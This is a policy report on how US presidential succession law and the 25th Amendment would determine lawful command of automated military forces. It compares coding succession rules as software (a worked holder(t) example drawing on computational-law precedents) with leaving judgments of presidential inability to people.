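# Presidential succession law and continuity-of-government plans as rules for automated forces

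## Who commands when a president dies or is disabled, and why machines would need to know

The president of the United States is commander in chief of the armed forces, and the Constitution and federal statutes determine who takes over when a president dies, resigns, loses office or becomes too ill to serve. Succession is the transfer of an office, or only its powers, to another person under a rule fixed beforehand. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of the American succession rules between 1787 and 1967, for people to read and apply. The armed forces now also have weapons, vehicles and command software that can act on an order without a person carrying out each step. This report calls these systems automated forces, and it matters whose orders to them are lawful.

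An officer who hears that the president has been shot can ask whether the president is conscious, where the vice president is, and whether anyone has signed a transfer of power. The officer can also hold a doubtful order until the answers come in. Software can do neither unless an engineer builds in the ability. When an order arrives, the program needs a rule that takes the available facts and returns either the name of the person in command or "unresolved" and an instruction for what to do next. People also make mistakes about succession, as Secretary of State Alexander Haig did on live television in 1981, but a colleague in the room can correct them.

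Passwords and codes can show that an order came from the vice president, but not whether the vice president had the power to give it at that moment.

### What the Constitution provides

The original rule is a single clause in Article II, quoted in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Neale, 2018), a Congressional Research Service report. If the president dies, resigns, is removed or suffers an "Inability to discharge the Powers and Duties of the said Office", then "the Same shall devolve on the Vice President". Congress may provide by law for cases in which neither can serve. The clause is flawed because "the Same" could mean the office or only its powers, and because it sets no procedure for deciding that an inability exists.

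The Constitution originally left unclear whether a vice president became president or only acted as one, and who could declare a president disabled. When William Henry Harrison died in April 1841, Vice President John Tyler insisted that he had become president, though some members of Congress objected that he was only acting as one. James Garfield lay disabled for eleven weeks after a gunman shot him in July 1881, and nobody took over his powers. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 and stayed in office until March 1921, while his wife and his doctor hid how ill he was.

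Congress proposed the 25th Amendment in 1965 and the states ratified it in 1967. Section 1 turns Tyler's reading into law: on the president's removal, death or resignation, "the Vice President shall become President" (National Constitution Center, *The 25th Amendment of the U.S. Constitution*). This is the easy part to program, because one event leads to one successor. Under Section 2, a president fills an empty vice presidency by nominating someone whom a majority of both houses must confirm. Filling the vacancy matters because the rest of the amendment depends on there being a vice president.

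Section 3 covers a president who knows he or she will be unable to serve for a time. The president sends a written declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the vice president is absent. The vice president then becomes acting president, exercising the president's powers without holding the office. The president can end the arrangement with a second letter, without anyone else's agreement. Neale reads the text as requiring both congressional officers to receive the declaration before it takes effect, and thinks electronic delivery would arguably be enough.

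George W. Bush used Section 3 of the 25th Amendment to hand over his powers during colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007, for a little over two hours each time. His letters cited the amendment, so a fairly simple program could have interpreted them correctly. Ronald Reagan's letter of 13 July 1985 was less clear. Before cancer surgery under full anesthesia, he handed his powers to Vice President George H. W. Bush, who held them from 11:28 in the morning until 7:22 in the evening. But Reagan also wrote that he did not believe the drafters had meant the amendment for such situations. John Feerick, the leading scholar of the amendment, and Birch Bayh, the senator who steered it through the Senate, both concluded that Reagan must have used Section 3 anyway, since he had no other lawful way to transfer his powers. A human reader can follow that reasoning, but a program written to look for an express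 invocation of Section 3 would have treated Reagan as still in command while he was unconscious during surgery.

Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not step aside. To invoke it, the vice president needs the agreement of more than half of the "principal officers of the executive departments". The drafters settled that this phrase meant only the department heads, not other officials with Cabinet rank, such as the ambassador to the United Nations. There are now 15 departments, so the vice president needs eight of their heads when every post is filled. Congress may by law give the Cabinet's role here to another body. Neale describes two 2017 bills that would have done so, but neither became law.

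The sequence runs as follows:

1. The vice president and the Cabinet majority send the Speaker and the president pro tempore a written declaration that the president is unable to serve. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
2. The president may at any time send the same two people a declaration that no inability exists. The president then resumes power unless the vice president and the Cabinet majority object.
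3. They have four days to object, by sending a new declaration that the president is still unable to serve.
4. If they object, Congress decides, and if it is out of session it must assemble within 48 hours. It has 21 days, which run from receipt of the new declaration or, if Congress was out of session, from the day by which it had to assemble. A two-thirds vote of both houses keeps the vice president in charge. Any other outcome, including no vote at all, returns the powers to the president.

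Together, the limits allow a contested case to last 27 days from the president's letter. The president remains in office throughout and can send a new declaration of recovery any number of times. The process cannot start without the vice president, so if the whole Cabinet signed and the vice president refused, the president would stay in command. No vice president has yet invoked Section 4.

The amendment does not define inability. In the 1965 Senate debate, Bayh explained it as meaning that a president is "unable either to make or communicate his decisions" about his own fitness. Richard Poff, one of the framers in the House, described two cases, one in which the president is unconscious or paralyzed and another in which mental debility prevents him from making any rational decision, including the decision to stand aside. Readings from a hospital monitor might be enough to establish the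 first case, but the second requires judging whether the president can still decide rationally.

The drafters dealt with this by requiring signatures rather than defining inability. Under Section 4, the president's powers transfer when two named officers of Congress receive a document signed by the right people, whatever the president's medical condition. A computer could in principle check for that document, count the names on it and start a clock, which is a large part of why automating succession is worth taking seriously. But the text has gaps, such as who holds the powers during the four days allowed for contesting a president's claim to have recovered.

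### The line of successors and the line of command

If there is no president or vice president able to serve, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 (3 U.S.C. § 19) lists 17 officeholders who can act as president, in order. Whoever takes over does not become president. The Speaker of the House is first, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate. The heads of the departments are next, roughly in the order in which Congress created the departments: the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense, the attorney general, and the secretaries of the interior, agriculture, commerce, labor, health and human services, housing and urban development, transportation, energy, education, veterans affairs and homeland security.

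Every successor must meet the constitutional requirements for the presidency, so a secretary of state who is a naturalized citizen is skipped. The Speaker and the president pro tempore must resign their seats in Congress before acting as president. A Cabinet successor must have won Senate confirmation before the vacancy arose and must not be under impeachment by the House. A Cabinet officer who is acting as president must give way if a Speaker or president pro tempore later becomes able to serve. A computer could store the line of succession as a table of 17 rows, with someone responsible for keeping every row up to date, but the correct name could change within hours.

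A different statute, section 162 of title 10 of the US Code, governs command below the president. It sets the chain of command, the ordered line of people through whom military orders lawfully pass. The chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one function. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, may pass orders along but by law commands no forces. An older military term, national command authority, covers the president and the defense secretary together with their deputies and successors.

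The two statutes interact awkwardly. The chain of command in section 162 applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", so it depends on who is president. The defense secretary is also in both the line of succession and the chain of command. A defense secretary who takes the oath to act as president thereby resigns from the Cabinet, leaving the post directly below the president in the chain of command vacant.

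Continuity-of-government plans are meant to keep lawful leadership working after an attack or disaster. They cover where leaders shelter, how they communicate, and who takes over an agency's work when its head is dead or out of reach. The most familiar practice is the designated survivor, a Cabinet member who stays away from the Capitol when the president addresses Congress there, so that a single attack cannot remove the whole line of succession. George W. Bush's 2007 directive NSPD-51 defined continuity of government as a coordinated effort within the executive branch to keep essential national functions going through a catastrophic emergency. The plans are supposed to carry out succession law and cannot lawfully change it, though much of their content is secret.

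### Why the question has become practical

Most automated systems will never receive an order directly from a president. A drone takes its instructions from an operator or a local commander, and by then people higher up have normally settled who is in charge. A machine is more likely to need to know who is in charge when fewer people stand between it and the president, and when software moves from weapons into headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the move into headquarters is well under way, and that policy should treat software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

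On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Much of it is about acquiring AI faster and from more suppliers. Trump also gave the secretary of war (his administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

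The memorandum defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who pass orders and control down the line in pursuit of a lawful objective. "Succession" here means the order from top to bottom and doesn't refer directly to one president replacing another, but presidential succession law determines who is at the top. The definition assumes that the designation is known, which is usually safe. But in the days after a president and a vice president have sent Congress contradictory letters about whether the president can serve, the two sides disagree about who is "properly designated", and a system built to respect the chain of command would have no settled answer to look up.

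The memorandum's technical definitions rest on the same assumption. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behavior toward "a given set of objectives", and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Neither definition specifies who sets the objectives or takes the corrective action. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, command starts with the American public, passes to the president whom voters elect and ends with the individual service member. That description would fit poorly if a secretary of agriculture were acting as president, because the secretary would not have been elected, yet the secretary's orders would be just as lawful under the 1947 act.

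Two former officials assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations soon after it came out, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use of a deployed system: the company that made it, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, welcomes the emphasis on a human chain of command, which he says experts of both parties have wanted for years. He adds that it only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. Neither was writing about succession, but Horowitz's condition would be especially hard to meet during a fight over who is president.

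The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive. Horowitz wrote in June that its substance was unknown, and the update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. The latest confirmed text is therefore the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in effect since 25 January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement in line with their intentions must break off or get further input from an operator. This is a sensible fallback for a machine that has lost track of its target, but it presupposes a commander whose authority nobody disputes, and other law determines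 who is president. It is unclear whether a new version would go further, and the public may see only part of the answer because Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11.

In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day timetable allowed enough analysis and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that outsiders have had trouble judging even the existing policy because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

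For now, the Pentagon's position is that operators and their superiors in the chain of command must answer for whether an AI tool is used lawfully. A defense official told NOTUS that this responsibility does not lie "within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). On that view, no machine needs to work out who the president is, because a person will already have done so. This may not always hold. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In October a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI"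 aren't always followed, report shows*). Both concern AI in general, but an officer with seconds to approve a strike would struggle to check whether the order behind it came from the right president.

The Pentagon also plans to bring its robotic forces together. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with powers resembling those of a military service, to speed the adoption of drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. He set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for it over the following year (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of first permanent commander, and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous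 Warfare Command*). A combatant command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. If legislation does not come, under the memo's fallback, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

If Congress creates it as a combatant command, section 162 would put its four-star commander two steps below the president. That one headquarters would oversee a large share of the military's robotic forces. As with every other command, the lawfulness of its orders would depend on someone having correctly identified who was at the top of the chain of command.

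There are three broad answers to how that identification should reach the machines. The first, rules as code, translates succession law into a program that takes agreed facts and returns a name. The second leaves the decision to people, and automated forces act only on a certified determination, a signed statement by named officials or institutions that a legal fact such as inability holds. The third is law-following AI, a system designed to read the law itself and refuse orders it judges unlawful.

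## The case for writing succession law as code

Rules as code is the most direct of the three answers, and programmers have already tried it on other kinds of law. Tax software is the clearest success so far. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) says it succeeded because the inputs are mostly dates, amounts and reference codes, the reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and every piece of evidence links back to a document.

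Succession law consists of similar material, largely an ordered list of offices, plus some dated letters, a count of signatures and two vote totals. Most of it defines who counts as president or acting president once certain events have happened, and very little tells anyone how to behave. Coders have long practice with definitions. According to Wiles, DAPRECO, a coded version of provisions from the European Union's data protection regulation, contains 619 defining rules, compared with 271 obligations and 76 permissions.

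Inability would be very hard to code, but Section 4 spares the programmer by tying the transfer of power to a signed declaration.

Another argument for an official program is that unofficial versions will exist without one. Command software that records who may give orders already contains a crude version of succession law, even if it is only a name that a staff officer types into a field. If five contractors build such systems, each has to decide what happens to that name when a president goes under anesthesia, and they may decide differently. The same concern underlies the Rules as Code programme at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) summarizes the programme's case that governments should publish an official machine-readable version of their rules, because otherwise everyone who implements a rule has to reinterpret the text alone.

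### A program that names the commander

The program, holder(t), takes a time t and returns the name of the person who holds the president's powers at that time, or "undetermined".

The code needs a roster and a log. The roster lists who occupies each relevant office on each date: the president, the vice president and the 17 statutory successors, 15 of whom are also the principal officers of the executive departments. It also records the facts that determine each successor's eligibility, such as citizenship at birth or the date of Senate confirmation. The log lists deaths, resignations, removals, declarations and votes in chronological order. For each declaration, it records who signed and when each of the two congressional officers received it.

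At any moment the program is in one of six states.

| State | What holder(t) returns | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| President serving | The president | A Section 3 letter starts a voluntary transfer; a Section 4 declaration starts an involuntary one |
| Voluntary transfer | The vice president, as acting president | A second letter from the president restores the president |
| Involuntary transfer | The vice president, as acting president | The president's denial of any inability opens the four-day period for a reply |
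| Denial awaiting reply | "Undetermined" | A valid reply sends the matter to Congress; four days without one restore the president |
| Congress deciding | The vice president, as acting president | A two-thirds vote of both houses continues the involuntary transfer; any other outcome restores the president |
| No president or vice president able to serve | The first qualified person on the statutory list | A change in the roster can put someone else first |

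The president's death, resignation or removal ends any of the first five states and makes the vice president president. The fourth state returns "undetermined" because the amendment does not plainly settle who holds the powers during those four days. The text is clearer about the period when Congress deliberates. As reproduced in Constituting America's *Amendment XXV of the United States Constitution*, it says that the vice president "shall continue" as acting president after a successful vote, and that otherwise the president "shall resume" the powers. Those verbs make sense only if the vice president has been in charge throughout the debate. A coder could extend the same inference to the four days, but a cautious one would keep "undetermined".

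Some events cannot be entered in the table. Feerick (2015) points out in *Presidential inability* that the amendment makes no provision for a disabled vice president, so no document could record that disability in the log.

Suppose a president falls ill and nobody disputes who signed which documents or when they arrived. Every seat in Congress and the Cabinet is filled, Congress is in session, and every member votes.

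| Day | Event | holder(t) from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Congress's two officers receive a declaration from the vice president and 8 of the 15 principal officers | The vice president, as acting president |
| 3 | They receive the president's denial | "Undetermined" |
| 6 | They receive a reply from the vice president and the same eight officers | The vice president, as acting president |
| 20 | 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives vote that the president is unable to serve | The vice president, as acting president |

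The arithmetic is simple. With seven signatures instead of eight, the program would have stayed in its first state and kept returning the president's name. The reply on day 6 comes three days after the denial, within the four-day limit, and gives Congress 21 days to decide, until day 27. If Congress had been out of session, it would have had until day 8 to assemble and until day 29 to decide. Two-thirds of 100 is 66.7, so the Senate needs 67 votes, and the House needs 290, which is exactly two-thirds of 435.

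If only 289 representatives vote to keep the president from resuming the powers of the office, the president gets them back, even if all 100 senators vote to withhold them. The same happens if the House votes unanimously to withhold them but only 66 senators agree. A single representative can therefore decide who commands the armed forces, and the program would register the change as soon as someone entered the final count in the log.

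A program like this has advantages over a staff officer with a copy of the Constitution. Two machines with the same roster and log always return the same name, whichever company built them. An investigator can replay the log to see why a drone treated an order as lawful at 3:15 and not at 3:20. Engineers can test the program on thousands of simulated crises before a real one. When it returns "undetermined", the machine can follow an instruction that commanders chose calmly beforehand, such as to hold its position and start nothing new.

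Congress and presidents could also make the law easier to code. Fordham Law's *Presidential Succession Clinic Report* recommends that a president prepare a prospective declaration of inability, which would let the vice president start a transfer in an emergency when the Cabinet has no time to act. holder(t) would then have to recognize one more type of document, but it would have fewer signatures to count.

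### What happened when people coded other laws

Researchers have been coding statutes for more than forty years. In 1983 a group of computer scientists translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen, into Prolog. A Prolog program is a set of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they did it. Their rule for whether someone is a citizen on a given date checks that the person is alive, acquired citizenship on or before that date and has not lost it in between. With the president's powers in place of citizenship, the rule becomes the core of holder(t):

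```
x holds the president's powers at time t
    if x is alive at t
    and x acquired the powers at time t1
    and t1 is no later than t
    and not [x lost the powers between t1 and t]
```

The first version of their program recorded only that someone was a citizen. A later subsection required the group to record when the person became one and under which provision, and a section on children whose parents marry after the birth required dates for parenthood too. The act also did not say when a person acquires citizenship. The group assumed that it was at birth or, for an abandoned baby, on the day someone found it. That choice mattered little in an experiment. In succession law, the equivalent question is whether powers pass when a letter leaves the White House or when it reaches Congress, and the answer could determine whether an order given in between was lawful.

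When the statute used a vague term such as "good character", Sergot and colleagues had the program assume that the condition was met, instead of judging it, and state the condition in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They found less ambiguity than they had expected, and could usually tell which meaning Parliament had intended. But they had picked a favorable statute, which was fairly self-contained and had no court decisions on it yet. They also tested the program on only a limited number of cases and never meant it for real use.

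One of their shortcuts would be dangerous in a military system. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that the program treated anything it could not establish as false. The group defended this for statutes that list every case in which a condition holds. A holder(t) built the same way would treat the lack of a presidential denial in its log as proof that the president had sent none. After an attack on Washington, the letter might exist but be missing from the log because the communications link was down. holder(t) would therefore need a separate value for "unknown" and would have to return "undetermined" more often.

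Catala, a newer programming language for statutes by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, handles missing and clashing answers more carefully. Its design follows the way legislators write, with a general rule first and exceptions afterwards. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes how it evaluates such a rule. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it produces a "conflict" error. If none applies, it returns the general rule's result when that rule's condition holds, and produces an "empty" error when it doesn't.

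Both errors would be useful in holder(t), because "undetermined" can mean that the law points to two commanders or to none. A machine might reasonably respond differently in each case. If two people had plausible legal claims, it could still carry out an instruction that both had confirmed, but if there were no claimant, nobody would have the authority to confirm one.

Catala has been used in French public administration, where the rules are intricate and mostly numerical. Coding the rules for family benefits exposed a bug in the official software of the Caisse d'Allocations Familiales, the agency that pays them. According to Heydari and Leowald, the agency's program departed from the legislature's intent on fine distinctions that became visible only when someone wrote the law out formally. Coppola reports that the group behind Catala also compiled the French tax code into a verified program.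 Both sets of rules are much longer than the 25th Amendment and the 1947 act combined, so the length of succession law is no obstacle to coding it.

Benefit and tax rules are applied constantly, though, and claimants complain when the result is wrong. Election law is a closer comparison to succession law, since it is used less often and decides who holds office. Coppola, at the University of Udine, measured how much depended on how a coder read the law for electing Italy's Chamber of Deputies.

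The law divides 245 proportional seats among coalitions and parties nationally, then distributes those seats among 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party first receives the whole number of seats its votes earn. The leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders, excluding any party that has already reached its national total. The text does not specify the order in which officials should work through the constituencies, or whether they should check for parties that have reached their total once or after every seat. A researcher named Crafa had earlier found three ways to carry out the instructions. Coppola wrote a program for the whole procedure, from raw votes to named deputies, and ran all three on the results of the 25 September 2022 general election.

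| Reading | Procedure | Result on the 2022 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Finish one constituency before starting the next, checking for full parties all the way | 4 deputies lose their seats to 4 others, compared with official practice |
| Whole seats first | Hand out whole seats everywhere, then leftovers one constituency at a time, checking all the way | 2 seats that no rule in the text can fill |
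| Official practice | Hand out whole seats everywhere, check once, hand out all leftovers, then correct any party that has too many | 389 of the 391 seats modelled match the official winners by name |

The two mismatches in the last row are among four seats that the Chamber's elections committee has put under investigation, so the program was probably as accurate as the official record allowed. Under the sequential reading, reversing the order of the constituencies replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders gave 560 different outcomes. In Sardinia, one leftover seat went to the centre-left on a remainder of 0.0062, the smallest in the election. The Five Star Movement had a remainder of 0.6781 there, but by that point in the count it was already over its national total.

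Coppola stresses that each instruction in the provision is clear, but the text doesn't specify their order, which is why lawyers reading clause by clause tend to miss the problem. Section 4 also has several steps with deadlines, so it could have the same fault. In the orderings that Italian officials have documented, the ambiguity affected which of a party's candidates were elected but not the party's strength. Succession law fills only one position, so two readings that lead to different results would put different people in command.

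### Finding the gaps before a crisis

Supporters of rules as code say that trying to code a law is useful even when it fails, because a programmer who cannot finish the program has found a gap in the law before a crisis. Sergot and colleagues thought that many of the advantages of writing rules in logical form did not depend on running them on a computer, because writing them this way helps drafters find and remove ambiguity. Home Office officials who had worked on the nationality act made a similar point when they saw the group's program in January 1984.

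The 25th Amendment doesn't say how to count its "four days." In the worked example, suppose the president's denial arrives at 10 a.m. on day 3. If "four days" means 96 hours, the time for a reply runs out at 10 a.m. on day 7. If it means four calendar days after the day of receipt, the time runs out at midnight that night. A reply that arrives at noon on day 7 is therefore too late under the first reading, which puts the president back in command, but valid under the second, which sends the dispute to Congress. German civil law has explicit rules for counting time, which Heydari and Leowald use as an example of law that is easy to code. Under those rules, a period triggered by an event starts the day after the event, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day.

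It is also unclear whether a failed vote is final. If the House reaches only 289 votes on day 20, Congress still has a week left and might try again. One programmer could treat the vote as final and restore the president that day, while another could wait until day 27, when the 21 days the amendment gives Congress to reach two-thirds run out. For that week the two programs would name different commanders. Congress could probably deal with both problems by adopting procedures in advance, when agreement would be far easier because nobody knows which side they will favor.

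However, lawmakers don't always close a gap once it has been found. Under an earlier Italian electoral law, which used the whole-seats-first method, seats went unassigned in 1994, 1996 and 2001, and the text in force in 2022 still had no rule for a seat left unassigned in this way. American lawmakers have also known about some of the gaps in succession law for decades, and they may be no more likely to act on a program's error message than on scholars' warnings.

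Coding a law can also hide an ambiguity, if the programmer picks one reading without noticing that there was a choice. Coppola cites an electronic vote count in New South Wales, Australia, where the legislation was unclear about one step in transferring votes. The certified software followed a defective reading and changed the result of a council election. A holder(t) with such a mistake would return a name, without warning, in cases where it should return "undetermined".

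The usual protection against misreading a law is to test the program on past cases. Coppola's first version misread three of the provisions around the disputed one. These errors were found because the program produced the wrong winners, and the official minutes of the count showed the correct procedure. Nobody can test Section 4 this way because no vice president has used it. Section 3 has only a few past transfers to test, including Reagan's ambiguous letter of 1985.

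Using a language model for the translation carries the same risk. In January 2024 Wiles asked GPT-4 to turn four English rules into code and accepted all four results, sometimes after corrections. Three were wrong, and Wiles noticed this only much later, while preparing the paper. One rule required people to leave a room if they were blond or not wearing a tie, but the code required everybody to leave. The test was tiny and the model is now very old, and current systems would do much better. But the faulty programs all ran and looked right, and Wiles argues that a more capable model's translation would still need independent checking.

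### Is constitutional law the wrong kind of law to code?

Some people who want more coded law would leave out the Constitution. Wiles proposes to formalize only the law that can be formalized and ought to be executable. Roughly, this includes tax, financial regulation, data protection and rules for operating machines, but excludes constitutional interpretation. Wiles's reason is that some legal vagueness is deliberate. Words such as "reasonable" have open texture, meaning that they are clear in central cases but unsettled at the edges, which leaves room for context and changing social norms.

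A succession program for automated forces falls awkwardly on both sides of that line, because it is a rule for operating machines whose content is entirely constitutional and statutory law about the presidency.

People who write law as code often get reliable results by leaving out the difficult parts. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky et al., 2026) encodes American bankruptcy rules about which possessions a debtor may keep, in order to generate 9,765 test questions with computable answers. To make the answers objectively correct, it omits provisions that depend on subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", and any provision that its notation can't express. That is sensible for a test of language models, but a program that has to determine who commands the armed forces can't omit the hard provisions, because they are the ones that would matter in a crisis.

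The coders' best answer is that the drafters of Section 4 already did much of this work. The vice president, the Cabinet and Congress must apply the vague word "inability", and the program needs only their conclusions. Sergot and colleagues handled "good character" similarly, by leaving it to the user.

Heydari and Leowald go further and argue that code can help even where judgment is unavoidable. In their proposed system, a language model would translate law into an extended version of Catala, and a separate, much smaller program would check the result. For deadlines and similar calculations, the checker would guarantee that the answer follows from the coded rules. For contested questions, it would guarantee only that the argument covers every required step in the right order. One of their examples, from constitutional law, is whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect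 on interstate commerce, for which they list five factors drawn from Supreme Court cases. The checker would require a finding and a written justification for each factor, but it could not verify the language model's judgment about whether an activity is "economic in nature."

They also argue that the line between codable and uncodable law moves. Each time a court decides a doubtful case, it also settles cases with similar facts, so fewer remain in doubt. For example, after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 on marijuana grown for personal medical use, lower courts no longer had to decide whether growing it counted as economic activity.

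This is a good argument for commercial law, which has many precedents, but it is much weaker for presidential inability because courts have had no Section 4 transfer to review. The process that is supposed to narrow the doubt has hardly begun. The system is still a proposal, and Heydari and Leowald say they have not tested it against other kinds of legal AI. They also concede that their checker cannot determine whether the coded rule is the right one. If a programmer wrongly decided that "four days" meant 96 hours, the checker would confirm that a reply after 97 hours was late.

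The case for code is strong where succession law involves counting, once someone with authority has supplied the missing counting rules. It is weaker for deciding what belongs in the log, such as whether an ambiguous letter is a declaration. Wiles notes a similar weakness in tax software, where illegal results come mostly from how people sort real events into accounting categories and rarely from the calculation.

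No published encoding of American presidential succession law has come to light, so holder(t) remains an illustration. The nearest precedent models a different part of the Constitution. The logician Kurt Gödel reportedly told the judge at his citizenship hearing that the Constitution would allow a dictatorship, but his reasoning has not survived. *Modelling the US Constitution to establish constitutional dictatorship* (Zahoransky and Benzmüller, 2020) expresses a later scholar's version of the argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. In the model, one amendment removes the Constitution's protection of each state's equal vote in the Senate, and a second then gives all legislative, executive and judicial power to the president. Isabelle confirmed that no dictatorship exists under the original Constitution or after the first change, but that one exists after the second.

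The model is very small, with three institutions and four moments in time. Even so, neither version of the first amendment was satisfactory. One demanded too much and the other was true whatever happened, so the model in effect drops the old restriction from its assumptions instead. Other formal work on constitutions is further from the subject. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), for instance, comes with a version in the proof language Lean, but it deals with voting rules.

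*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for delivering coded law to machines. It would register AI agents, a term the paper uses broadly enough to include autonomous weapons, and tie each one to legal instruments that software evaluates whenever the agent acts. Those instruments could include the legislation in force at that moment. The paper argues that existing technical protocols can show that someone authorized an agent but not "whether that authority was validly granted". A working holder(t) would answer part of that question for military orders. This system is also still a proposal, and the paper lists testing it in practice among the open questions.

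## The case for leaving the decision to people

People who take this position accept software that counts signatures or tracks deadlines. They object to letting a program judge whether a president is fit to command, and to defining fitness in advance so that a program can judge it. They read the word "unable" in the 25th Amendment as leaving that decision to particular officials, so in their view a machine that made the decision itself would not be applying the law more exactly.

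### Clear cases and doubtful ones

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher of law, made the best-known argument for this position in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly keeps out cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart thought every general word in the law has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". This open texture makes words such as "reasonable" hard to code.

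Hart argued that drafters can shrink the doubtful area but can't get rid of it, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts. Drafters who ban vehicles from a park without thinking of toy cars haven't decided whether quiet matters more than a child's fun. Whoever applies the rule to the first toy car has to make that choice. Hart allowed that people could apply rules mechanically in a world with a fixed set of features, all known beforehand, but ours isn't like that.

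The American legal theorist Lon Fuller objected the same year that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's makers were hardly thinking of memorials. If Fuller was right, the case against automation is stronger, because a machine can safely treat fewer cases as obvious.

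In *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, the law professors Kalt and Pozen write that a president in a coma is plainly "unable" and one who gives a bad speech plainly isn't. Four cases show how quickly the answer becomes unclear between these extremes.

Unconsciousness alone doesn't settle whether a president is unable to serve. Every president is unconscious for several hours a night, and nobody calls a sleeping president unable, because an aide can wake the president up. Senator Bayh gave a sharper example in the 1965 debate, which Feerick quotes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment—Section 4*. Bayh said a president unconscious for 30 minutes "when missiles were flying toward this country" might be disabled only temporarily, but the consequences would be severe. Half an hour under anesthetic is medically the same on a quiet morning as during an attack, so whether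 the president is unable to serve also depends on what is happening outside the hospital.

Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment is harder to apply when a president is impaired but can still speak. After the Iran-Contra scandal, some White House aides found Ronald Reagan "inattentive and inept", and departing staff suggested considering Section 4. Howard Baker, the chief of staff, quickly rejected the idea as unfounded. Kalt and Pozen ask whether the same symptoms would have been enough to invoke Section 4 if they had lasted longer or got worse, which the amendment doesn't specify.

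An erratic president still makes many decisions. Applying Poff's test of whether a president can still decide rationally requires separating irrational orders from unwise ones, and a president's critics and supporters often disagree about that distinction.

A kidnapped president may be healthy and lucid but still unable to do the job, and could be issuing orders at gunpoint. Kalt and Pozen list kidnapping by an enemy among the situations the Twenty-Fifth Amendment's drafters had in mind. Herbert Brownell, President Eisenhower's former attorney general, told a House committee in 1965 that a president traveling abroad and briefly out of reliable contact might also need to hand over power. A purely medical definition of inability would therefore miss cases the drafters cared about, even if doctors never disagreed.

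### Why the drafters wrote no definition

At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, John Dickinson asked how far the term "disability" extended and who was to judge it. The records contain no reply. Kalt and Pozen observe that the 25th Amendment's framers largely answered who should judge a disability but didn't try to settle what counts as one.

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment's drafters deliberately left "inability" undefined. Fordham Law News (2017) quotes Feerick, who helped draft the amendment, as writing that they judged "a rigid constitutional definition was undesirable" because real cases might not fit it neatly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) also concludes from the hearings and debates that the framers wanted to leave later officials room to handle emergencies nobody had thought of. This reasoning is close to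 Hart's argument about toy cars.

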